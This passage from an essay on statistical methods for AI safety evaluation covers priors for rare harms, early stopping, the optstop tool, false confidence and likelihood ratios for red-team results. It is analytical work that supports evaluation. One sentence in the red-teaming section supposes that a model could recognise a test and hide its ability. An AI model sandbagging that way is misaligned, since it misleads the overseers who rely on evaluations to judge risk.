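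θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula works equally well for harmful answers. Suppose the developer was aiming for a rate of 0.01%.

| Agreed prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Confidence after 0 in 300 that it is at most 1% | Confidence after 0 in 300 that it is at most 0.1% | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 13% | 5,710 |
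| 50% | 95% | 57% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 830 |

The 300 trials are strong evidence for the 1% claim but almost none for the 0.1% claim, where they raise a confidence of 50% only to 57%. A developer who reports 92% confidence in the 0.1% claim has to admit to having been 90% confident before the test. The prior with half its weight on "never" also started at 50% but reached 99.8%, because it spread the other half evenly up to 100%, and 300 clean trials could easily rule out nearly all of those rates. The conservative method puts that half just above 0.1%, where the trials can rule out very little.

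Good prior evidence can still greatly reduce the testing required. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car would need only 69 million miles if there is already 90% confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if there is only 10%. Failures also increase the miles required. In one of their examples with a single fatality, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior.

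They also consider evidence from earlier versions. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. An AI developer who wants to reuse a predecessor's clean record would have to justify a figure like 99%, which is hard to do when the new model has new abilities.

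Even if a system passes every test, the method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the agreed facts give no reason to believe in anything better. A more serious limit is that somebody has to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, with similar evidence behind them, that turned out to be safe. Reliability engineers can sometimes look this up, but it is much harder for language models, because few earlier models have been tested enough to reveal a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests. The conflict of interest therefore remains, but it now affects only one number, which outsiders can question.

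Cautious assumptions can also lead to overly optimistic conclusions. The worst prior for one question may be too optimistic for another, so Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing it. Winkler and colleagues describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives a cautiously high false-positive rate, which implies that she had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate implies about 5%, so the cautious assumption understated the danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a related problem in records that count a system's failures but don't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. Assessors who tried to use such records conservatively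 could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### The choices behind a frequentist report

Bayesians respond to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that frequentist reports also depend on choices, which usually go unstated. Evaluators choose the null hypothesis, which determines whether an inconclusive test counts for or against the model. They also choose when to stop testing, and this affects the p-value. The p-value of 0.077 is based on a plan to run 40 tasks. If the evaluators had planned to continue until the 15th success, and it came on the 40th task, the p-value would be 0.054, while the posterior would still be 5.9%.

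Analysts also choose a statistical model. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, cite copper measurements from drinking water that three distributions fit well. The three give vastly different confidence intervals for the centre of the measurements, and analysts can't tell from the data which is right. Gelman and Hennig would rather drop the words "objective" and "subjective" and ask whether analysts have explained each choice and tied it to evidence that others can check. By that standard, a well-documented prior could be better than an unexplained confidence interval. In Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, Christian Robert agreed that the problem goes well beyond priors but doubted that new words would make this clearer to everyday users.

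The counter-charge is correct, but Bayesians still make an extra choice, because they have to choose a prior as well as a statistical model. The prior is also harder to audit than most choices. A regulator can require developers to register the null hypothesis and the number of tasks in advance, and check afterwards that they complied. Registering a prior in advance stops a developer from changing it after seeing the results, but doesn't show that it was reasonable. Gelman and Hennig acknowledge that when a prior describes a single unknown quantity, the data provide only a weak test of it.

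How much the choice of prior matters depends on the test. With 15 successes in 40 tasks, the choice of null hypothesis can mislead a minister as badly as a slanted prior. With no harmful outputs in 300 trials, the upper confidence limit is about 1% for anyone who accepts that the trials were independent, while the posterior probability can be almost anything, depending on the prior. The limit is stable because it only excludes rates that would make such a result unlikely, which is easier than working out how probable each rate is. A regulator who has to decide whether the rate is below 0.1% can't do so from this limit and will have to rely on some prior opinion of the model, whether or not anyone writes it down.

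## Whether posterior probabilities keep error rates under control

A regulator who rules on hundreds of models will sometimes clear a dangerous one, whichever statistics the reports use. Frequentists don't object to Bayesian calculations as long as someone also works out how often the resulting decisions will be wrong.

Suppose the regulator clears a model when the posterior probability that its true rate exceeds 50% is below 5%. With a flat prior and 40 tasks, this rule is the same as a p-value cut-off of 0.05, and it clears 4.0% of models that are exactly at the threshold. The expert who expected true rates near 20% and chose a Beta(4, 16) prior would get a posterior probability of 3.4% for a model that solved 19 of the 40 tasks. With that prior, the rule clears 44% of models that are exactly at the threshold, even though the report for each cleared model gives a probability below 5%.

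Both figures can be correct, because the 5% refers to the cleared models and the 44% to the models exactly at the threshold. The 5% holds only if the prior matches the models being tested. If true rates followed the second expert's prior, fewer than one in 1,000 cleared models would be over the threshold, because such models would be so rare. Drug regulators have had to decide which of these error rates to control, and their best-known Bayesian trial controlled the frequentist one.

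### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine in a trial of about 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Polack and colleagues reported the results that December. A later review, *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, reports eight cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, and an efficacy of 95%, with an interval from 90.3% to 97.6%.

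The statisticians worked with the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group. If the groups are the same size and the vaccine reduces the risk of disease by a proportion E, its efficacy, the expected share is (1 − E)/(2 − E). This is 50% for a vaccine with no effect and 0.7/1.7, or 41.2%, for one with 30% efficacy. The prior for this share was Beta(0.700102, 1), which has a mean of 0.4118 (Senn, 2021), the share expected at 30% efficacy. It had the weight of fewer than two cases and gave about a 54% probability to an efficacy above 30%.

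The companies fixed the rule for success beforehand. At the final analysis, the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30% had to be above 98.6%. They could stop early for success at an interim analysis only if the probability was above 99.5%. They chose these cut-offs by simulating trials of a vaccine with exactly 30% efficacy and checking that no more than 2.5% of them ended in success.

The final analysis was planned for 164 cases, and the rule allowed at most 53 of them in the vaccine group. A vaccine with 30% efficacy would meet that limit a little over 1% of the time. The interim analyses accounted for the rest of the 2.5%. The actual data gave a posterior probability above 99.99% that efficacy exceeded 30%, and about 98% that it exceeded 90%.

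The trial shows that an analysis can report a posterior probability and also guarantee an error rate. It was an easy case, though, because no reasonable prior could have changed the conclusion after 8 cases against 162. The companies also used a prior that contained almost no information, so they avoided the conflict between the second expert's 5% and 44%. Even so, Ji and Yuan (2026) found in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis* that published accounts had labelled the trial's credible intervals as confidence intervals.

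### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials covers rules that let a company claim success if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. The draft describes three ways to choose c. The company can adjust c until no more than 2.5% of ineffective drugs would pass, as in the vaccine trial. If everyone accepts the prior as an accurate summary of what is known, the FDA can decide directly whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is tolerable. Or the two sides can weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

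The second option is the one that departs from past practice. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome it in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They argue that if earlier trials suggest a drug works, an error rate calculated by assuming it does nothing is no longer a meaningful measure of the design. They also write that the FDA still insists on the frequentist error rate when the prior is noninformative, but the draft says only that calibrating to that rate "may be useful" in those cases. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* quotes a trade group that wants the agency to state more clearly when it expects calibration.

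The argument for dropping the frequentist rate is weaker for AI. The FDA's examples mostly involve earlier trials of the same drug or in related patients, and its own reviewers can examine those trials. A developer's prior belief that a model is safe often rests on the developer's own account of its training, and the evaluation is meant to test that belief. The 44% concerns a model that the second expert thought almost impossible, but the regulator commissioned the test in case the expert was wrong. Viele (2026) notes in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* that experts differ, so the agency will need some way to ensure that two companies face similar requirements for their priors. The same difficulty would apply to rival AI developers.

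The draft's advice on checking a design transfers more easily to AI evaluation. It separates the analysis prior, which the company will use to interpret the results, from design priors, which represent other plausible views of the truth. A simulation draws thousands of true values from a design prior, generates a trial for each, applies the success rule with the analysis prior, and counts how many of the declared successes are mistaken. The FDA wants to see the code and the results under several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

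The regulator can run the same check on the 40-task test. If true rates follow the prior of the first expert, who expected models to solve about 60% of the tasks, about 38% of the models cleared under the second expert's prior would be over the threshold, compared with 9% of those cleared under a flat prior. Using the first expert's own prior would lower the figure to about 2%, but only 1% of all models would be cleared. A regulator who saw these numbers before the test would know how much the decision depended on the second expert being right.

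The draft also asks companies to specify the prior in advance, include evidence that counts against the drug, explain which sources they left out, and report how many patients' worth of information the prior contains. None of this is binding yet. The FDA labelled the draft "not for implementation" and took comments until March, and it was still a draft in June, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

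### Stopping early

Evaluations are expensive, so evaluators would like to look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. Doing this with ordinary p-values increases the error rate, because each look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If evaluators check after 10, 20, 30 and 40 tasks and clear the model the first time the p-value is below 0.05, they will clear 7.4% of models that are exactly at the 50% threshold, compared with 4.0% if they check only once, after all 40 tasks. If they kept testing and checking indefinitely, they would eventually clear all of them. Frequentists can allow for repeated looks with a stricter cut-off, but they have to know the evaluators' plan for when to look and when to stop.

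Many Bayesians say they need no such adjustment. A posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the observed data, and neither depends on whether the evaluators planned to stop early. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* argues on these grounds that vaccine trials could monitor the posterior continuously ("open book") rather than at a few planned looks. Jeffrey Rouder, a psychologist, supported the claim with simulations in 2014. He drew the true effects from the prior and let simulated experimenters stop when they liked. Among experiments that ended with the same posterior odds, the hypothesis was true in the proportion those odds implied, with or without early stopping.

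Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied that this works because Rouder drew the truth from the same prior he used in the analysis. Researchers often use default priors that nobody believes, and then the guarantee can fail. The table shows how both arguments apply to the 40-task test. In each row, the regulator uses a flat prior and clears a model as soon as the posterior probability that the model is over 50% falls below the cut-off.

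| When evaluators look, and the cut-off | Models exactly at 50% that they clear | Share of cleared models that are dangerous, if true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% | Share of cleared models that are dangerous, if 900 models are at 50% and 100 are at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 tasks, 5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 31% |
| After 10, 20, 30 and 40 tasks, 5% | 11.8% | 1.6% | 55% |
| After 10, 20, 30 and 40 tasks, 2% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 35% |

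When true rates are spread evenly, the flat prior is correct and Rouder's point holds. Repeated looks raise the share of cleared models that are dangerous from 0.4% to 1.6%, still well below the 5% that the reports allow. When most models are at the threshold, the flat prior is wrong and the rule does badly even with one look. With four looks, more than half of the cleared models are dangerous. In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Harrell defends unlimited looks but accepts a similar condition. He says the errors are acceptable by definition if the analyst and the reviewer have the same prior, but a developer and a regulator will often have different ones.

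A stricter cut-off largely solves the problem, as it did in the vaccine trial. In the last row, the regulator requires a posterior below 2% at every look, and the error rate for models at the threshold falls back to 4.6%. The regulator still clears 76% of models with a true rate of 30%, compared with 81% for a single look after 40 tasks. More than half of the models cleared under the stricter rule need no more than 20 tasks.

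De Heide and Grünwald also object that some default priors depend on the stopping plan. Jeffreys's prior for a success rate is Beta(0.5, 0.5) if the evaluators always run 40 tasks, but his rule gives a different prior if they continue until the 15th success. For a model that solves 15 of 40 tasks, the posterior probability that its success rate is over 50% is 5.6% under the first plan and 4.7% under the second. A regulator with a 5% cut-off would clear the model only under the second plan. Evaluators who use such priors therefore can't claim that their stopping plan is irrelevant.

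### The AI Security Institute's stopping tool

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published optstop, a program that determines when to stop an evaluation. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, cites the principle that a posterior is valid whatever the stopping rule. The program fits a hierarchical model and stops the evaluation when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points, or when more data barely narrow it. This rule is safer than those in the table because it depends on how precise the estimate is, not on which side of the threshold it falls.

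Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, or about 2,000 trials. The institute ran every trial and recorded where the program would have stopped, so it could compare the shortened test with the full one. The program would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials overall, and between 59% and 84% for pass-or-fail questions, the kind in the running example. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on the shortened and full tests differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

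These comparisons show that the short test nearly reproduces the long one, which is useful for measuring average performance, but they don't show how close either is to the true rate. In a separate simulation with known true rates, Pilditch found that the statistical model's 94% intervals for pass-or-fail scores contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples rather than a fault in the model, and says that optstop guarantees the width of an interval but not its coverage. A regulator who reads the published interval as 94% certain will still be overconfident.

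Rare harms are a harder case for a rule based on width. In a simple statistical model with one success rate and a flat prior, evaluators need nearly 1,900 tasks to get a 97% interval narrower than five percentage points if the rate is near 50%. If the AI model never succeeds, they need only 68. An AI model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests has about an even chance of giving none in 68 requests. Pilditch added a safeguard against this, so the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%. In the simple statistical model, this raises the required number of clean trials from 68 to about 350. Like the 300 clean trials in the earlier example, these would make a harm rate of 1% unlikely but could hardly rule out 0.1%.

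The nine settings did not test this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately. In the setting with the largest saving, the program would have stopped after 54 trials, leaving at least 146 of the 200 questions untried. That may not matter to someone who wants the average score, but stopping early could miss the one request that a model never refuses, and the average would not show this.

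### When ignorance looks like safety

Early stopping leaves evaluators with less data, and less data sometimes makes a posterior more reassuring. The best-known example comes from satellite tracking. To decide whether to move a satellite out of another object's way, many operators calculate the probability of a collision from the estimated paths. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, studied why this probability falls when the tracking data are very poor.

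If precise data show two satellites on course to miss each other, the probability of a collision is low. As the data get worse it rises, because the satellites could be closer than they seem. Beyond some point it falls again. The uncertainty now covers such a large area that very little of the probability lies in the small region where the satellites would touch. Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the calculated probability is only

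1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

where R is the combined radius of the two satellites and S is the standard deviation of the error in their relative position. When S is ten times R, which Balch and colleagues describe as normal, the result is 0.5%. The operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the data show, including when the satellites are about to collide.

Acting on much smaller probabilities helps only up to a point. A NASA team treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. With S at ten times R, that rule detects about 91% of impending collisions. At 20 times R, it detects 65%, and beyond about 34 times R, it detects none. For two objects with a combined radius R of five metres, it detects none once the error S exceeds about 170 metres.

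Balch and colleagues then proved that the problem is general. Their false confidence theorem applies to any posterior that spreads its probability smoothly over a continuous range. Whatever the true value is, the posterior will almost always give a high probability to some false claim about it. The proof uses a range around the true value so narrow that it contains hardly any of the posterior. The claim that the true value lies outside this range is false, yet its probability is close to 100%. For instance, if a model's true rate is exactly 50%, a flat prior and 40 tasks will always give a probability of about 99% or more to the claim that the rate is not between 49.9% and 50.1%.

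The main reply to the theorem is that the claims it affects may not matter in practice. No regulator needs to know whether a rate is between 49.9% and 50.1%. Balch and colleagues themselves say that analysts must check case by case whether the affected claims matter. The statisticians Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder argued in 2020 that the satellite problem comes from calculating the distance between satellites from a distribution over their positions, and that a distribution built directly for the distance avoids it. Bayesians can also defend the 0.5%. If the paths could be anywhere in a wide area, most such encounters will be harmless, and an operator who dodged every one would run out of fuel. But this defence requires the prior to match the real population of encounters, and it does little to help an operator who wants to detect nearly all the collisions.

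False confidence is a minor problem when the threshold is in the middle of the scale, because the flat prior starts from even odds. But the prior gives success rates above 90% only a 10% probability before anyone has run a task. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards once a model's success rate is more likely than not to be above 90%. If the developer runs five tasks and the model solves them all, the probability that its rate is above 90% is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. No result on five tasks could trigger the safeguards, just as no tracking data of a certain quality could trigger the NASA alarm.

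If a model counts as dangerous when its true success rate exceeds 99%, a flat prior gives a 1% probability that it is dangerous before any testing. A regulator who clears models when the probability of danger is below 5% would therefore clear an untested model, or one that had solved four tasks out of four. If a model is dangerous only when its true rate exceeds 50% on each of five separate steps, independent flat priors also give a low probability of danger before testing, about 3%. For rare harms, as in the example of no harmful answers in 300 trials, a flat prior instead overstates the danger.

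### What a report could add

The simplest safeguard is to print the prior probability beside the posterior. A minister who reads only "47% likely to be above the threshold" may feel mildly reassured. Adding that the probability was 10% before the test, which produced five successes in five attempts, would show that the evidence points towards danger and that there is very little of it. The report could also give the highest and lowest probabilities that the test could have produced. If the highest is below the level at which the regulator would act, the test can't inform the decision, and evaluators can work this out before paying for the test.

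Balch and colleagues recommend a different rule for satellites. The operator draws a region of uncertainty around each one and moves a satellite whenever the regions overlap, which limits the share of missed collisions to a level chosen in advance. In an AI evaluation, the regulator would clear a model only if its upper confidence limit was below the threshold. Poor data then make clearance harder. With no tasks, the limit is 100%, and four successes in four tasks can never exclude a true rate of 99%. A report can include both this limit and a posterior, and a large gap between their conclusions would suggest that the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

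Evaluators should also simulate the whole rule, with the prior, cut-off and planned looks they will use, and report how often it would clear a model whose true rate is exactly at the threshold. For a test with 40 tasks, this takes a few seconds on a laptop. Nobody has to agree on a prior, because the simulation fixes the true rate.

The result still depends on how realistic the simulated tasks are. The 4.0% figure for a single look assumes 40 independent tasks. If the tasks came in four groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, the same rule would clear about 10% of models at the threshold. A developer who wanted to publish a low error rate could leave the groups out of the simulation, so a regulator would need the code and the task list as well as the result.

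## Reporting the strength of the evidence and leaving the prior to the reader

A published posterior mixes the evaluator's prior with the test result, and a reader who rejects the prior can't easily separate the two. Evaluators could instead publish only the test's contribution as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. The minister would then combine that ratio with their own prior.

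### Updating odds by hand

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. With odds, Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the earlier example, where dangerous models have a true success rate of 50% and safe ones 40%, the chances of exactly 15 successes in 40 tasks were 3.66% and 12.28%, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.4 in favour of "safe". Two ministers with different priors can both use this published ratio. One who starts with even odds ends with odds of 3.4 to 1 that the model is safe, which is the same 23% probability of danger as before. A more worried minister, who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model is dangerous, ends with odds of 4 to 3.4, or a 54% probability of danger.

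The mathematician I. J. Good gave an argument for measuring evidence by this ratio. Suppose the evaluators also toss a fair coin and add the outcome to their data. That halves the probability of the data under both hypotheses, but the strength of the evidence should stay the same because the coin has nothing to do with the model. A measure that depends only on the two probabilities must therefore depend only on their ratio.

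The ratio depends on which two hypotheses are compared. If the safe rate were 20% instead of 40%, the same 15 successes would be about seven times more probable at the dangerous rate than at the safe rate. An evaluator who chose the hypotheses after seeing the result could make it look reassuring or alarming.

A threshold hypothesis such as "above 50%" covers many rates, so to find the probability of 15 successes under it, evaluators have to average over those rates and decide how much weight each one gets. Statisticians usually call the resulting ratio a Bayes factor. With equal weights, the Bayes factor is about 16 in favour of a rate below 50%. The expert who expected success rates near 60% would also get about 16, but the expert who expected rates near 20% would get only 1.2, because 15 successes would be unlikely at most of the low rates this expert expected. A Bayes factor for a threshold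 therefore lets readers choose their own prior odds between "above" and "below", but it still depends on the evaluator's assumptions about the rates on each side.

### How forensic scientists report evidence

Courts have long faced the problem that experts know the test but only the decision-makers know the rest of the case. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) approved a guideline on how experts should report the value of their findings. The guideline was intended for nearly sixty laboratories, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), and the Dutch institute had worked this way since 2010.

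Under the guideline, an expert states how probable the findings would be if the prosecution's account were true and how probable they would be if the defence's account were true. The expert doesn't state the probability that either account is true, which is for the court to judge. If nobody can formulate an alternative account, the expert must say that the value of the findings cannot be assessed. ENFSI also warns that both accounts could be false, since they need not cover every possibility.

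Before examining anything, experts should normally decide which two accounts to compare and how probable they consider the possible findings. In one of the guideline's examples, a suspect is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many glass fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but finds only two, which match one pane. Switching to the narrower question of whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading. The examiner has to assess the small number of fragments, and the absence of any from the other pane, against the original accusation.

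Experts can report the ratio as a number or in words. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, a ratio of 2 to 10 gives "weak support", 10 to 100 gives "moderate support", and a ratio above a million gives "extremely strong support". The 15 successes in 40 tasks would count as weak support for a true rate of 40% rather than 50%.

### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), two statisticians at NIST, challenge the logic of this arrangement in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They point out that Bayesian theory describes how a person should revise their own beliefs, so the likelihood ratio must be the decision-maker's own, as the prior is. The theory does not justify multiplying a juror's prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio, because the juror might have considered different scenarios or chosen a different statistical model.

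Lund and Iyer use an example about glass to show how much the likelihood ratio can depend on the choice of model. An examiner compares the refractive index of ten fragments from a broken window with that of five fragments from a suspect. The ratio depends on how much the index varies within one window and between windows. Lund and Iyer had 49 measurements from a single window and 2,269 from different pieces of glass. They tried many distributions that fitted those data acceptably, and the ratio changed substantially depending on which they used.

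In a second example, they simulated fingerprint comparisons scored by a computer. The highest score among 100,000 pairs from different fingers was 36, so if a new pair scores 37, the ratio depends on what the analyst assumes about how often different fingers score above 36. They recommend that experts list sets of assumptions from loose to strict and report the range of ratios that each set allows.

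Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, argue that the objection is a straw man because nobody wants jurors to adopt an expert's ratio without question. The expert explains the ratio, the other side cross-examines the expert, and jurors accept, reject or adjust the number. They also deny that there is a "true" ratio that the expert's figure could deviate from, since a ratio describes someone's state of knowledge. They agree that experts should check how sensitive the ratio is to the assumptions behind it, but say this is already normal practice.

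The reply is persuasive for a trial with two well-prepared sides, but less so for an AI evaluation, where the developer often chooses the hypotheses and the statistical model, and nobody cross-examines the developer before the minister reads the result. A regulator that wanted likelihood ratios would itself have to arrange for someone to challenge them, for instance by having an independent team recalculate the ratio under other assumptions.

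### A clean result on 520 prompts

Red-team tests, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave, are a good place to try the method because the prior matters so much when the result is clean. Kaur supposes that a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, produces no harmful answers. Kaur then compares a given harm rate with half that rate, since developers commonly claim to have halved a harm.

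At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean result on 520 independent prompts is 59%. At 0.05%, it is 77%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of 44%. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a clean result are 0.54% and 7.4%. The result is then about 14 times more probable at the lower rate, and someone who started with equal probabilities should give the higher rate a probability of about 7%.

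For a harm rate p and n prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Setting this equal to a target and taking logarithms gives the number of prompts needed. To make the lower rate k times more probable relative to the higher one, evaluators need

n = ln(k) / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]

which is close to 2 × ln(k) / p when harm is rare. As with the rule of three, a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts.

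| How far a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate | Prompts needed: 1% against 0.5% | Prompts needed: 0.1% against 0.05% | Prompts needed: 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How large a shift to demand depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes.

The ratio also helps with results that are easy to misjudge. If one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven, because evaluators would expect about five harmful answers at 1%. A journalist may well report it as bad news anyway. The same result favours 0.1% over 0.05% by a factor of about 1.5, because evaluators would expect fewer than one harmful answer even at 0.1%.

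Kaur's ratio of 14 comes from comparing a harmful-answer rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. A clean result has only a 7.4% chance even at 0.5%, so the true rate may well be below both. If Kaur had instead compared 1% with a model that never gives a harmful answer, the same test would have given a ratio of about 186. On ENFSI's scale, that would raise the support from "moderate" to "moderately strong".

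### Testing the test

A clean result is informative only if the test would probably have found a problem if there were one. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to run the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, as a laboratory runs a test on a sample known to be positive. Evaluators also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model.

Suppose a team of experts elicits dangerous behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure with a new model is then nine times more probable if the model is acceptable (90% against 10%). To provide equally strong evidence that a model's rate of dangerous behaviour is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, an ordinary prompt set would need about 4,400 prompts, all without dangerous behaviour. If the team also succeeded with 85% of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times more probable for an acceptable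 model, and even five independent failures would provide less evidence than one failure by the original team. Readers therefore need to know how often a developer's red team succeeds with acceptable models as well as with dangerous ones.

An expert may try a hundred prompts in one campaign, adjusting each based on the last answer. Kaur counts this as one trial because the prompts depend on one another, and counting them as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A similar problem arises if the new model recognises the test and hides its ability, because the success rate on the known dangerous model would then overstate the chance of catching the new one.

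Few developers publish enough data for anyone to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine reports on leading models from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and attempts. This appears to be a result in Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328. The evaluators sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. It therefore lacks the rate of harm per answer, which matters most to users because they receive answers rather than prompts. More recent reports may give more complete counts.

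The calculations also have limits. The harm rates are assumptions, because published estimates for leading models are sparse, and the formula requires independent trials. The rates of 90%, 10% and 85% are only illustrations. The false-alarm rate is especially hard to measure, since evaluators would need models they already know to be acceptable. If they have to guess it, Lund and Iyer's objection also applies to that guess.

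### Can an official use the ratio?

An official who has never set a prior may not know how to use a figure like "14 times more probable". The evaluators could help by reporting the posterior probability for several different priors.

| Probability of the higher harm rate before the test | After 520 clean prompts: 1% against 0.5% | After 520 clean prompts: 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 8% |
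| 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 90% | 40% | 87% |

The right-hand column clearly shows that the test contributed little. The official still has to choose a row, and the most likely error is to skip that step. Someone who hears that the result is 14 times more probable at the lower rate than at the higher one may conclude that the lower rate is itself 14 times more probable, and so has a probability of 93%. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. That figure is right for a reader who started with even odds, but an official who started out 90% sure of the higher rate should end up about 60% sure of the lower one.

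Research on jurors suggests that explaining the method isn't enough. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers that presented likelihood ratios to people such as students, potential jurors and criminal-justice professionals. In many studies, researchers asked for people's odds before and after the evidence and calculated the likelihood ratio implied by the change. People nearly always changed their odds too little. When an expert gave a ratio of a million, the typical participant often acted as if it were less than ten.

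Conversion charts like the table above did not clearly help. When the ratio was 25 in one study, the typical participant treated it as 4.5 to 9 without a chart and 4.1 to 5.4 with one. Participants also misread verbal descriptions. In another study, 64% of those who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt treated it as evidence of innocence, compared with 13% of those who saw a number. A minister might similarly read "weak support for the claim that the model is safe" as a warning.

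Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of expert testimony, with or without an explanation of the likelihood ratio. For people who started with even odds, the correct answer and the prosecutor's fallacy coincide. Among the other participants, 3% of those who heard the explanation used the ratio correctly, compared with 0.7% of those who did not. The fallacy was about equally common in both groups, at 13% and 17%.

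These results may understate what people understood, since a juror who suspects that the laboratory erred is right to discount a ratio of a million. Ministers, unlike jurors, also have advisers. But the results give little reason to think that an official reading a report alone would combine the ratio with a prior correctly. The ratio is more useful to a regulator's technical staff, who could set a prior as a matter of policy, multiply the prior odds by the ratio, and give the minister the resulting probability.

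### Publishing a whole curve

Evaluators can also avoid choosing hypotheses for the reader by publishing a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data at each possible true rate. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed that scientists report likelihood functions instead of p-values. Readers can divide the function's value at one rate by its value at another to get the likelihood ratio for that pair. If the tasks are independent, anyone can plot the function from the two numbers 15 and 40, which is a strong reason to publish exact counts. If the tasks come in groups, readers also need the results for each group.

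Unlike a likelihood function, a posterior curve gives the probability that a rate is above 50%, or any other threshold the reader chooses, but it requires a prior. Some frequentists instead offer a confidence distribution, which combines the confidence limits at every level into one curve. If the 90% upper limit for a rate is 48% and the 95% upper limit is 51%, the curve assigns 5% confidence to the range between them. Many readers would mistake this curve for a posterior because it looks just like one.

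In the running example, the two kinds of curve nearly agree. A confidence distribution built from upper limits gives 7.7% confidence that the rate is above 50%, which equals the p-value. One built from lower limits gives 4.0%, and the average of the two is 5.9%, which matches the posterior under a flat prior. The two confidence distributions differ because successes come in whole numbers, and the difference is small for most purposes.

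The gap between versions of a confidence distribution is much larger for rare harms. After 300 trials with no harmful answers, the version built from upper limits gives 26% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the version built from lower limits gives 100%, and the average of the two gives 63%. A developer could therefore choose a favorable version without mentioning a prior, so a regulator who accepts confidence distributions would need to specify the version before the test.

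## From a test score to a claim about real capability or risk

The 6% posterior in the running example applies only to tasks like the 40 in the test, under the same conditions. A minister worries about what the model could do elsewhere, such as helping someone carry out an attack. To draw conclusions about that from the test, evaluators have to argue that the test is a good guide, and they can be wrong about this even if every calculation is correct.

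### Where a test and the world can differ

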